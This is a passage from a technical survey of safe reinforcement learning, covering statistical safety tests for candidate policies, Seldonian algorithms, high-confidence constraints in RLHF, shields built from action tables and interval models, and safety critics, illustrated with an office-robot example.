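### Why a search finds the errors in the estimated safe set

Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate policies for the office robot, and each of them enters the strip in 3% of deliveries. The limit is 2%, so none is safe. The designer runs every candidate for 200 simulated deliveries and accepts those with at most four violations, an observed rate of 2% or less. The chance that a given candidate passes is

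$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{200}{i}\,0.03^i\,0.97^{200-i}\approx 0.28 .$$

About 280 candidates pass and form the estimated safe set, but all of them are unsafe. About two ($1000\times0.97^{200}\approx2.3$) show no violations.

Even a pool of mostly safe policies doesn't help much if risk and reward rise together. Suppose 900 candidates take the courtyard route, with a violation probability of 1% and a reward of 6 per delivery, and the other 100 pass the stairs, with 3% and a reward of 8. About 95% of the first group and 28% of the second pass the same test, so the estimated safe set contains roughly 853 safe policies and 28 unsafe ones, making it 97% safe. But the selection phase picks one of the 28 unsafe policies because they have the highest reward. If reward were unrelated to risk, it would pick an unsafe policy only about 3% of the time.

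A stricter test for each candidate is not enough either. The failure-free bound applies only to a policy that the designer chose before seeing the results. For such a policy, 149 deliveries without a failure are enough to show a failure rate of at most 2% at 95% confidence. But in the first pool, where every candidate is unsafe, the chance that at least one completes even 200 deliveries without a failure is about 90%.

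### A guarantee for every candidate at once

Let $\delta$ be the probability that a test wrongly certifies one particular unsafe policy. If the designer tests $n$ candidates and may end up with any of them, what matters is the chance of at least one false certificate. That chance is at most the sum of the individual ones:

$$\Pr(\text{some unsafe candidate passes})\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(\text{candidate } i \text{ is unsafe and passes})\le n\delta .$$

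*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that searching over just two policies can double the error rate. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result. If an algorithm tests $n$ policies for safety, each with confidence $1-\delta$, and returns the best one that passes, the probability that it returns an unsafe policy can be as high as $\min\{1,n\delta\}$. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 1, so there is no safety guarantee.

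Requiring each candidate to pass at the stricter level $\delta/n$ fixes this, because the total error is then at most $\delta$ by the same inequality, known as the union bound. For a 2% limit and a total error of 5%, each candidate needs $\ln(n/0.05)/\ln(1/0.98)$ clean deliveries, rounded up.

| Candidates listed in advance | Clean deliveries needed for each | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
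|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 47% |
| 27 | 312 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 491 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 833 | 1.5% |
| $5^{1000}$ (every fixed policy on the small floor plan) | about 80,000 | practically none |

The number of deliveries needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million adds fewer than 350 deliveries. The bound also holds when the estimates depend on each other, as they do when they all come from the same log. But the designer has to fix the list of candidates before looking at the data. Safe Bayesian search, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next one, also needs bounds that hold for all candidates together. This simple version of the bound is useless for an infinite class of candidates, such as all the possible settings of a neural network.

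### Splitting the data

Thomas and colleagues' 2015 method avoids the long list by using different data for the search and the test. Its inputs are a log of episodes, a baseline level of reward and an error probability $\delta$.

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate. For each policy it considers, the search predicts the lower confidence bound on reward that the later test would compute, given the size of the test set. Among policies whose predicted bound reaches the baseline, it takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, it takes the policy with the highest predicted bound.
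3. Compute the candidate's actual lower bound on the test set, once.
4. If that bound reaches the baseline, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

The search in step 2 may consider any number of policies, because the test episodes don't influence which one it picks. The test covers a single policy fixed in advance, so it can use the full $\delta$. Suppose the search for the office robot again ends with a policy that fails in 3% of deliveries. If the designer runs 149 new deliveries and requires that none has a violation, this policy passes about 1% of the time.

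The 2015 method reweights the test episodes by importance sampling, so it can evaluate the candidate without running it. Large weights make a confidence bound hard to compute, and the paper compares three ways to do it. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions but needs the most data. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap resamples the test set many times to see how much the average varies. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the method with the concentration inequality could improve the policy from 900 episodes. An incremental version of the method with the bootstrap found improvements from as few as 50.

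In this paper, an algorithm is "safe" if the probability that it returns a policy with expected reward below the baseline is at most $\delta$. This definition includes no condition on unsafe states, so a robot that delivers faster by cutting past the stairs would count as an improvement unless the reward included a penalty for entering the strip.

### Seldonian algorithms and the insulin experiment

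The 2019 paper extends the guarantee to any harm that a user can measure. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ is positive when a policy misbehaves. The probability is over random draws of the data. If many designers each collected their own log and ran the algorithm on it, on average at most a fraction $\delta$ of them would get a misbehaving policy. The guarantee therefore covers the whole procedure, including the search. By definition, returning "No solution found" does not count as misbehaving.

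For reinforcement learning, the paper uses

$$g(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r'(H)]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[r'(H)],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the existing policy, $H$ is the record of an episode and $r'$ is a score that is lower when the episode went worse. If $r'$ is $-1$ for deliveries that enter the strip and 0 for the rest, then $g(\pi)=p(\pi)-p(\pi_0)$. So "safe" here means no more harmful than the present policy. If the old controller enters the strip in 5% of deliveries, a new policy at 4.9% is acceptable. A designer who wants an absolute limit can replace $p(\pi_0)$ with 2%, since the general framework leaves the choice of $g$ open.

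Thomas and colleagues tried the idea on insulin dosing for a virtual patient, in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The patient eats three meals a day, of random size and at random times. Before each meal a formula gives the dose:

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood glucose}-108}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}.$$

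$CR$ and $CF$ are personal settings that a doctor has to tune. At first the simulation draws each day's settings at random, with $CR$ between 8.5 and 11 and $CF$ between 10 and 15. Some settings in this region often cause dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm may move to one of 27 preset candidates, each of which draws from a region with a quarter of the area. Because the settings stay the same for a whole day, evaluating a candidate takes one probability ratio per day, instead of the long products of ratios that make importance sampling unreliable elsewhere.

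The reward penalizes every departure from 108 mg/dL, twice as heavily below that level as above it. The constraint, with $\delta=0.05$, forbids any increase in a separate measure that counts only departures below that level. The algorithm first decides which of the 27 candidates are safe, then returns the safe one with the highest estimated reward, so it is a two-phase method. It does not split the data. With so few candidates, it can use the union bound. It computes one bound for each candidate and one for the existing policy, each with an error probability of $0.05/28$, or about 0.18%.

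In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that increased the low-sugar measure. A similar algorithm without the constraint often did when it had little data, even though its reward already penalized low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm sometimes found a new policy after one month of data and always did after about five months. This delay was only a small disadvantage, because the unconstrained algorithm needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its policies were safe, and the constrained one began to return policies frequently at about that point. In further tests on all ten simulated adults, with 32 trials for each constraint, the rate of harmful changes also stayed well below 5%.

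High blood sugar became more common because the constraint did not cover it. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned no solution in any trial. They checked the 27 candidates, and each one either broke the new constraint or lowered the expected reward.

### High-confidence constraints for language models

Chatbot developers often train a language model on people's comparisons of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a held-out safety test to this method. The language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the state, and a whole reply is one action, so an episode has a single step. To test a candidate, the researchers score its new answers to held-out prompts, so they don't need reweighting.

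The scores come from two separate models. People compare pairs of replies and mark which is more helpful and, independently, which is more harmful. A reward model learns from the first set of labels and a cost model $C$ from the second. If $y^+$ is the reply that people found more harmful, the cost model is trained to make

$$\Pr(y^+\text{ is more harmful than }y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-))}}$$

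as large as possible, where $x$ is the prompt.

An earlier method, Safe RLHF, maximizes reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Chittepu and colleagues replace that constraint during training with a pessimistic one:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[C]+K\,\hat{\mathbb S}[C]\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{n-1}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb E}$ and $\hat{\mathbb S}$ are the sample mean and standard deviation, $\tau$ is the cost threshold, $B$ is the number of samples in a training batch and $n$ is the number of held-out prompts. The $t$ values are the $1-\delta$ quantiles used in Student's t-test, and the researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra margin makes the trained model more likely to pass the final test and compensates for comparing many versions of the model on the same data during training.

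The final test computes a t-test upper bound on the average cost over the held-out prompts. If the bound is within the threshold, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found". With $\delta=0.1$ and 4,000 prompts, the bound is only about 0.02 standard deviations above the sample mean, so the test is nearly the same as checking whether the sample mean is within the threshold.

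In 30 trials, each using 1,000 training examples and the small model Qwen2-1.5B, the method never returned a model that was unsafe on a large separate dataset. With no failures in 30 trials, the failure-free bound puts the failure rate at no more than 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. But all 30 candidates passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

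A second experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B once at each of five thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. An OpenAI model acting as judge then compared the two methods' replies to 100 unseen prompts. It rated the new method's reply more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and less harmful in 46 and more harmful in 29.

The certificate applies to the cost model's scores, which may not match real harm. Comparisons between replies determine only differences in cost, so adding 5 to every score would fit the labels equally well. Safe RLHF fixes the zero point with extra training terms that push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave those terms out, so it is unclear what an average cost below zero means in their experiments.

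*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the Safe RLHF cost model is too sensitive to trigger words and not sensitive enough to a reply's meaning. A held-out test can't reveal these errors if it uses the same cost model as the training. The paper instead trains a cost model on absolute safety labels and reports about 92% agreement with human judgements.

Another weakness is that many harmless replies can offset a few very harmful ones in an average. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore fine-tunes language models under a chance constraint, which limits how often harm may exceed a threshold. Limiting average cost differs in the same way from limiting the probability of a violation in an episode.

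### Testing more than once

The guarantee covers one test of one candidate, but in practice designers keep improving their policies. Thomas and colleagues' 2015 paper includes a version that repeatedly collects new episodes with the best accepted policy and then tests another candidate. Each round has an error probability of at most $\delta$. The paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to $k\delta$, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds if $\delta=0.05$.

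The loop can discard its test episodes after each accepted policy or keep them for later tests. Keeping them gives every test more data, but earlier test results then influence which policies are tested later. The 2015 paper argues that this bias is small, and its experiments keep the episodes. The permitted share of policies wrongly declared safe was 5%. The observed share was zero in a grid world and in a marketing simulation built from a company's data, and below 0.6% in Mountain Car. The marketing results average only 10 trials, so zero errors there is weak evidence.

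Repeated testing is more likely to accept an unsafe policy when many unsafe candidates lie close to the limit. If a designer tests 20 policies in turn, each with a violation probability just over 2%, and stops at the first that completes 149 clean deliveries, the chance of accepting an unsafe policy is about 64%. Dividing $\delta$ by the 20 planned tests restores the guarantee, but each policy then needs 297 clean deliveries to pass.

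Testing candidates in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure lets every test use the full $\delta$. An unsafe candidate can get through only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses this method for prediction systems that may decline to answer. It builds and chooses a design on one part of the data, then tests a sequence of settings on separate certification data. The office robot's designer could rank routes from the courtyard to the stairs and test them in that order until one fails. However, a single unlucky failure near the start rules out every route after it.

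A simulator can generate fresh test data in every round. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) re-evaluates both the current best algorithm and its challenger on newly simulated episodes, so a lucky score doesn't carry over. The challenger wins if its average improvement exceeds one standard error. An equally good challenger would win about 16% of the time, so the rule is much too lenient for a safety test.

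Later work in reinforcement learning mostly keeps the single test but changes the quantities compared. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies a t-test to a candidate's expected total cost, estimated from the previous policy's trajectories, and requires the upper bound to be below a fixed limit. This test most closely matches the cost limits used elsewhere in safe reinforcement learning.

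*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) keeps the current driving policy unless the candidate's lower confidence bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. That estimate has no margin for error, so if it is too low, a worse candidate can replace the current policy. The insulin algorithm avoids this by using an upper bound on the current policy's performance instead.

### When no candidate passes

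With little data, a method often returns "no solution found" even when good policies exist, because a strict test rejects many of them. *CSPI-MT* (2024) argues that existing methods revert to the old policy too often because they use weak tests and have few chances to find an improvement. It proposes a more powerful test that can handle several candidates while still controlling the overall error rate.

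Splitting the data also weakens the search. With few episodes in the training set, Thomas and colleagues' 2015 method tended to find policies that looked excellent on that set but then failed the test. They therefore searched only mixtures of the old policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$, $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_0$, and chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation within the training set. If the old policy brakes with probability 0.4 and $\alpha=0.5$, the mixture brakes with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. In Mountain Car, this reduced the number of episodes needed with the concentration inequality from 900 to 400.

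Keeping the old policy is harmless only if the old policy is safe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines this problem in software that goes through repeated rounds of proposed edits. Each of its 432 cases offers a choice between the current program and two edited versions. In 25 cases, none of the three passed all 24 tests. Keeping the current program in those cases meant keeping an unsafe program 14 times and an otherwise incorrect one 11 times, whereas going back to the original program gave a correct one all 25 times. The 14 unsafe cases come from only three lines of descent, so they are far from independent. If the office robot's old controller exceeds the limit, the sensible fallback may be to park the robot.

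A passed test applies only to the conditions that produced the test data. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common after release, or that users may rephrase them to evade detection, and their guarantee covers neither case. Similarly, a test on data from the robot's autumn deliveries would not apply to a floor polished in January. The test also limits only the harm that somebody labelled, so a robot with a perfect record at the stairs may still run into people in the corridor.

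## Tables of allowed actions

Held-out tests judge finished policies one at a time, whereas a table of the actions allowed in each state can store a whole estimated safe set. For the small floor plan, with 1,000 cells and 5 actions, this table has only 5,000 yes-or-no entries, but if it allows two actions in every cell, it contains $2^{1000}$ policies. The selection phase can search them with almost any learning algorithm, because the algorithm only has to skip the forbidden actions. A table used this way is a shield, a rule that removes overly risky actions before the agent chooses.

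### Permissive strategies

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) considers a robot with a known model of its surroundings but unknown running costs, such as the energy it uses on each kind of floor. The estimation phase computes a permissive strategy, which is a table of the actions permitted in each state. Any policy that takes only permitted actions keeps the probability of ever reaching a bad state within a set limit. The robot then learns the costs by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state.

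A table of allowed actions can't permit every action that some safe policy takes. In an example from Junges and colleagues, the limit on the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.3, and taking action $a$ in one state and action $c$ in another leads there with probability 0.36. Changing either choice makes the policy safe. But a table that permits both $a$ and $c$ also permits the unsafe combination, so the designer has to exclude one of them, which also excludes some safe policies. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of minimal unsafe combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states, which makes an exact description of the safe policy set impractical.

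They settle for a table that is safe but incomplete, and find it with a constraint solver. Besides the permitted actions, the solver picks a number $p_s$ for each state that satisfies

$$p_s\ge\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{s'}\quad\text{for every permitted action } a,$$

with $p_s=1$ in bad states and $p_s$ no higher than the limit in the starting state. These conditions make $p_s$ at least as large as the probability of reaching a bad state under the worst permitted policy.

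After the robot has learned the lowest-cost policy in one table, the solver searches for another table. In a grid world with 625 states, where the robot must avoid a wandering janitor, the first table contained the best safe policy. For an exploration robot with 1,495 states, the best policy in the first table had a cost of 163.1. After seven tables, the lowest cost was 78.2, above the optimum of 72.9.

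### Violation-Guided Identification of Safety

Checking combinations of actions is slow. Westley and Rens judge each action separately in their method, Violation-Guided Identification of Safety (ViGIS). The designer lists $n$ constraints, labels the states $U_i$ that violate constraint $i$, and gives each constraint a tolerance $p_i$. If $k_i(s,a)$ is the per-step risk of violating constraint $i$, the violation measure is

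$$V(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\;k_i(s,a)-p_i\}.$$

Only risk above the tolerance counts. The table permits an action if $V(s,a)\le\beta$, where the threshold $\beta$ sets the overall aversion to risk.

Suppose the office robot has a tolerance of 0 for ending in the strip by the stairs and 10% for blocking a crowded corridor. If driving on has a 2% chance of ending in the strip and a 30% chance of blocking the corridor, its violation measure is $(0.02+0.20)/2=0.11$, so a threshold of 0.1 forbids driving on.

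The averaging makes $\beta$ hard to interpret when there are many constraints. With four constraints and no tolerance for violating any of them, an action with an 80% chance of going over a cliff and no other risk scores $0.8/4=0.2$, so a threshold of 0.2 would permit it.

ViGIS has two versions. The computed version fills in the table using a one-step lookahead with known transition probabilities. It checks every possible next state for every state and action, so the work grows with the square of the number of states. A 20×20 maze with four actions and two constraints takes about 1.28 million operations.

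The learned version doesn't need the transition probabilities. The agent explores a simulator with no task reward, starting each trial in a random state and stopping after a fixed number of actions. After each move from $s$ to $s'$ it updates a score:

$$\hat V(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\hat V(s,a)+\alpha\Big(W(s')+\gamma\min_{a'}\hat V(s',a')\Big),$$

$$W(s')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big\{0,\;\mathbb 1\{s'\in U_i\}-p_i\big\}.$$

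Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. This is Q-learning with violations in place of rewards and a minimum in place of a maximum. The score includes violations on later steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as it can from then on. It can therefore exceed 1, and Westley and Rens rescale the scores in their tables before comparing them with $\beta$.

The tolerances work differently in the learned version. If storms are the only constraint and the tolerance is 50%, an action with a 40% risk of a storm scores 0 in the computed version. In the learned version, each storm adds $1-0.5$ to the score and each dry move adds nothing, so the immediate part averages $0.4\times0.5=0.2$. The difference disappears when every tolerance is 0, as in the taxi and bank robber tests below.

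In the selection phase, the agent learns its task by ordinary Q-learning, with a mask that limits it to the actions the table permits. At each step it usually takes the permitted action with the highest estimated reward, but occasionally explores by picking a permitted action at random.

Westley and Rens ran each experiment 30 times. In the taxi world, a taxi drives on a 10×10 grid with cliffs, high-crime areas, potholes and storms, and it slips to one side or the other on 20% of its moves. In the bank robber task, a robber has to fetch money from a vault while a guard wanders at random. In cart-pole, a cart has to balance a pole while staying within 0.5 units of the centre. The table gives average violations per trial with $\beta=0$.

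| Test | Computed version | Learned version | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, four constraints | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.51 (pessimistic Q-learning) |
| Bank robber | 0 | 0 | above 0 (both comparison agents) |
| Cart-pole | not tested | 5.65 | 7.92 (same kind of network, no mask) |

Pessimistic Q-learning, an older method, was set here to give the worst next action as much weight as the best one. In the taxi world, it had more than twice as many violations as the computed version of ViGIS and over seven times as many as the learned version. But ordinary Q-learning earned far more reward than all three. In the bank robber game, where the agent always makes the move it chooses, the agent earned a high reward and was never caught with either version of ViGIS.

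Cart-pole has continuous states, so neural networks replaced the tables. The learned version reduced violations by 29%, but more than five per trial remained, which is a lot for a threshold of zero. A network's output is almost never exactly 0, so approximation errors probably affect which actions are allowed. The agent without a mask earned more on average after about 350 trials.

### Dead ends

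All of the computed version's violations in the taxi world happened in two cells, at corners where the cliff and crime areas overlap. Even the safest moves there have a 10% chance of slipping into a forbidden cell, so with $\beta=0$ the table permits no actions. Westley and Rens call this a dead end. The computed version still enters these cells because entering them is not a violation. The learned score also accounts for what happens after a move, which probably explains part of its advantage.

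The results above come from agents that, in a dead end, took the action with the highest expected reward. Westley and Rens also tried taking the action with the lowest expected violation, which led to fewer violations, and taking no action, which led to none. But an agent that stops needs somebody to restart or move it, and stopping is safe only where the hazards don't move. The office robot could wait near the stairs for help, but a car could not safely stop on a motorway.

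A relative threshold leaves no table entry empty, because the safest action in each state is always allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available. With a factor of 0.5, for example, the shield allows any action with at most twice the lowest risk. This kind of shield doesn't limit absolute risk, so it allows the safest action even if that action's risk is 40%.

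### Why a cap on each action does not cap the visit rate

Policy C, which always drives slightly too close, keeps within a per-step cap of 0.2% yet enters the strip in about 33% of 200-step deliveries. The cap also ignores what happens after entry. If the robot then stays stuck for the rest of the delivery, its visit rate is

$$v=1-\frac{1}{200}\sum_{t=1}^{200}0.998^{\,t}\approx 18\%,$$

almost ninety times the cap.

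Many shields therefore estimate the risk of an action over a longer period, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. But an agent seeking reward usually doesn't act that way. It can take a small permitted risk now and another at the next step, and the table doesn't include the risk already taken.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests a shield that permits an action if the agent can continue from it with at most a 5% risk of a violation. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policies still had a violation in 8.3% of episodes, mostly because the shield often found no action that met this limit and permitted the safest ones instead. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky road with more reward, then follows it for 100 steps. When the shield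 looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policies had a violation in 40.1% of episodes. Looking 100 steps ahead removed the violations but reduced the average reward from 9.57 to 5.12.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which every shield, even one that remembers the whole episode, either lets some unsafe policy through or interferes with a safe one.

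Their example works like a lift that takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and a route that always ends in an unsafe state, and the limit on the violation probability is 50%. A policy that takes the bad route on only one floor is within the limit. A shield that permits the bad route on both floors therefore also permits a policy that always fails, while a shield that forbids it on either floor interferes with a safe policy. A single delivery doesn't show what the robot would have done on the other floor.

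A designer can still enforce a limit on total risk if they accept losing some safe policies. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of past choices and add each one only if the riskiest permitted policy would stay within the limit. The order of the choices affects the result, because a useless choice added early can use up risk allowance and leave too little for a better one.

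*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead makes the remaining risk allowance part of the state. At each step, the agent chooses how to divide the allowance among the possible next states. Every policy that depends only on this enlarged state is then safe overall, and the best of them gets close to the highest reward that any safe policy can. Both methods require a known model, but the office robot's designer has only a log.

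### Interval models from logged data

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a log. They count how often each action in each state led to each next state, estimate the transition probabilities from these counts, and put an interval around each estimate. Its half-width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average is likely to lie from its true value:

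$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}}.$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains the action in that state, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true probability. The researchers allow a 10% chance that at least one interval in the model misses, and divide it equally among the possible transitions. With 100 transitions, $\delta$ is 0.001.

Suppose the log contains 200 corner cuts by the stairs, 4 of which ended in the strip. The estimated risk is about 2%, and the half-width is $\sqrt{\ln 2000/400}$, or about 0.14, so the true risk could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 16%. Reducing the half-width to one percentage point would take about 38,000 corner cuts.

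Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds when events are rare. If none of the 200 cuts had ended in the strip, the failure-free bound would limit the risk to at most 3.4% with the same $\delta$, while the Hoeffding interval would still reach about 14%. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter methods may exist and say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

The next step is to compute, for each action, the worst-case probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe state first. Let $V(s)$ be 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. Everywhere else,

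$$Q(s,a)=\min_{P\,\in\,\text{intervals}}\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

Taking the minimum means assigning as much probability as the intervals allow to the worst next states. The shield permits action $a$ in state $s$ if $Q(s,a)>1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the risk threshold.

Suppose a corner cut that misses the strip leads to a corridor with a worst-case success probability of 0.99. Then $Q$ for the cut is about $0.84\times0.99$, or 0.83. The worst-case risk is 17%, so a shield with $\theta=0.1$ forbids the cut. With the point estimate alone, the risk would be about 3% and the shield would permit the cut.

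All the intervals contain the true values with a probability of at least 90%. When they do, every permitted action has some continuation with a risk of at most $\theta$, but the agent need not follow it, as in the crossroads task. Galesloot and colleagues call a policy safe if it uses only permitted actions, and they ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable. A policy they call safe can therefore exceed $\theta$ over a whole episode.

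### Improving the behaviour policy inside the shield

The selection phase must find a rewarding policy that uses only the permitted actions, working from the same limited log. Galesloot and colleagues use SPIBB, the algorithm from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017). If an action appears in a state fewer times than a chosen minimum, the new policy copies the behaviour policy's probability for it. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

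"Safe" is again a relative term here, meaning not much worse than the behaviour policy. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result, which limits the loss to $\zeta$ if the log contains every action in every state at least

$$N=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

times. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In their 5×5 grid world with four actions and $\gamma=0.95$, a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would require about 8 million visits to each action in each state. SPIBB doesn't need this much data everywhere, because it copies the behaviour policy where data are scarce. However, its own guarantee becomes informative only if the chosen minimum is also in the millions. The experiments used minimums such as 5, 10 and 20.

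In a grid-world experiment, the behaviour policy scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Over 100,000 randomly generated logs, ordinary offline learning improved on the behaviour policy on average but produced catastrophic policies in the worst 1% of runs, because some actions appeared in a log only once or twice and a lucky outcome could make them look excellent. A variant of SPIBB that is also allowed to lower the probability of rarely seen actions stayed above the behaviour policy even in the worst 1%, although the improvement guarantee doesn't cover this variant.

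*Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) extends the improvement guarantee to behaviour policies that the designer has to estimate from the log. The office robot's designer would need this extension to handle the human driver's policy.

Galesloot and colleagues add the shield by removing the forbidden actions from the behaviour policy and sharing their probability equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded policy. Suppose the behaviour policy at a junction drives past the stairs with probability 0.5, takes the courtyard with 0.3, waits with 0.1 and reverses with 0.1, and the log has very few examples of reversing. Without a shield, SPIBB keeps 0.1 for reversing and gives 0.9 to the best of the other three actions, probably driving past the stairs.

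If the shield forbids the stairs, their probability of 0.5 is split equally among the other three actions. The probability of reversing rises to 0.27 and stays there because the log has too little data on reversing to justify changing it. The better of waiting and the courtyard gets the remaining 0.73. The robot then reverses more than a quarter of the time just because the shield removed another action. This is inefficient but not necessarily dangerous. With so few examples of reversing, the intervals are almost as wide as possible, so reversing passes the shield only if all its possible outcomes are safe enough.

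### Four benchmarks and the assumptions behind them

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield with SPIBB and with DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward over all runs and over the ten worst.

| Benchmark | States | Actions | Unsafe states | Risk threshold $\theta$ | Minimum count in SPIBB |
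|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 4 | five random traps | 0.2 | 3 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | 5 | a waterfall below the boat | 0.2 | 7 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 4 | holes in the ice | 0.2 | 3 |
| Pacman | about 118,000 | 4 | contact with a ghost | 0.01 | 3 |

The shield helped most with small logs. In Pacman, the ten worst runs with the shield had a higher average reward than all 1,000 runs without it, at every size of log. In Frozen Lake, neither shielded nor unshielded policies learned from little data reached the goal, but the shielded ones avoided the holes, while the unshielded ones took unsafe actions. With large logs, shielded and unshielded methods generally reached similar rewards.

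The experiments use average reward to measure safety. Only unsafe states give a negative reward, so a negative average shows that a policy sometimes enters them. With the shield, the average stayed above zero in three benchmarks and started slightly below zero in Random MDPs, where many actions carry some risk of eventually leading to a trap. A policy with a positive average may still enter unsafe states, because rewards from successful episodes can offset the negative ones.

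In some benchmarks, the shielded behaviour policy got worse as the log grew. More data narrow the intervals, so more actions pass the fixed threshold, including some risky ones. Much of the protection with small logs therefore came from wide intervals. Once the probabilities are well known, a threshold of 0.2 allows actions with up to a 20% risk. A designer who wants to stay below 2% needs a stricter threshold, which forbids more actions while data are scarce.

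Wide intervals also favour familiar routes. Brorholt and colleagues found that pessimistic intervals did not always lead to safer policies when their agent learned online. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The shield then kept it on that route, even though a safer one might have existed. Their agent ignored the shield on a small share of its moves to explore, but a fixed log provides no new data to narrow the intervals on an untried route.

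The guarantee assumes every state has at least one permitted action. In a state with none, Galesloot and colleagues permit the safest action and any others within a small margin of it, so $\theta$ no longer limits the risk there. The method also requires labels for the unsafe and target states, and a complete graph of which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. For the landing by the stairs, the designer has to list a slip into the strip as a possible outcome even if nobody has seen one. If the graph omits that transition, the model sets its probability to zero, so even the worst case excludes it.

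## Safety critics and backup policies trained before the task

A table needs an entry for every state, so it can't be used for a robot that steers by camera images or balances on four jointed legs. Researchers instead use a safety critic, a neural network that predicts the chance of a later failure from a state and an action. They first train the critic on failures from a simulator, a laboratory or a log. The agent then learns its task by trial and error, while the critic's predictions restrict its actions. Some methods switch to a backup policy, used only to return the agent to safety, when the predicted chance of failure is high.

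### Masking the actions that a critic scores as risky

The method of Srinivasan and colleagues is an early form of this pipeline. They call it SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. Their critic learns from a Bellman equation, which ties the score of an action to the score of the action that follows it:

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in U,\\[2pt] \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

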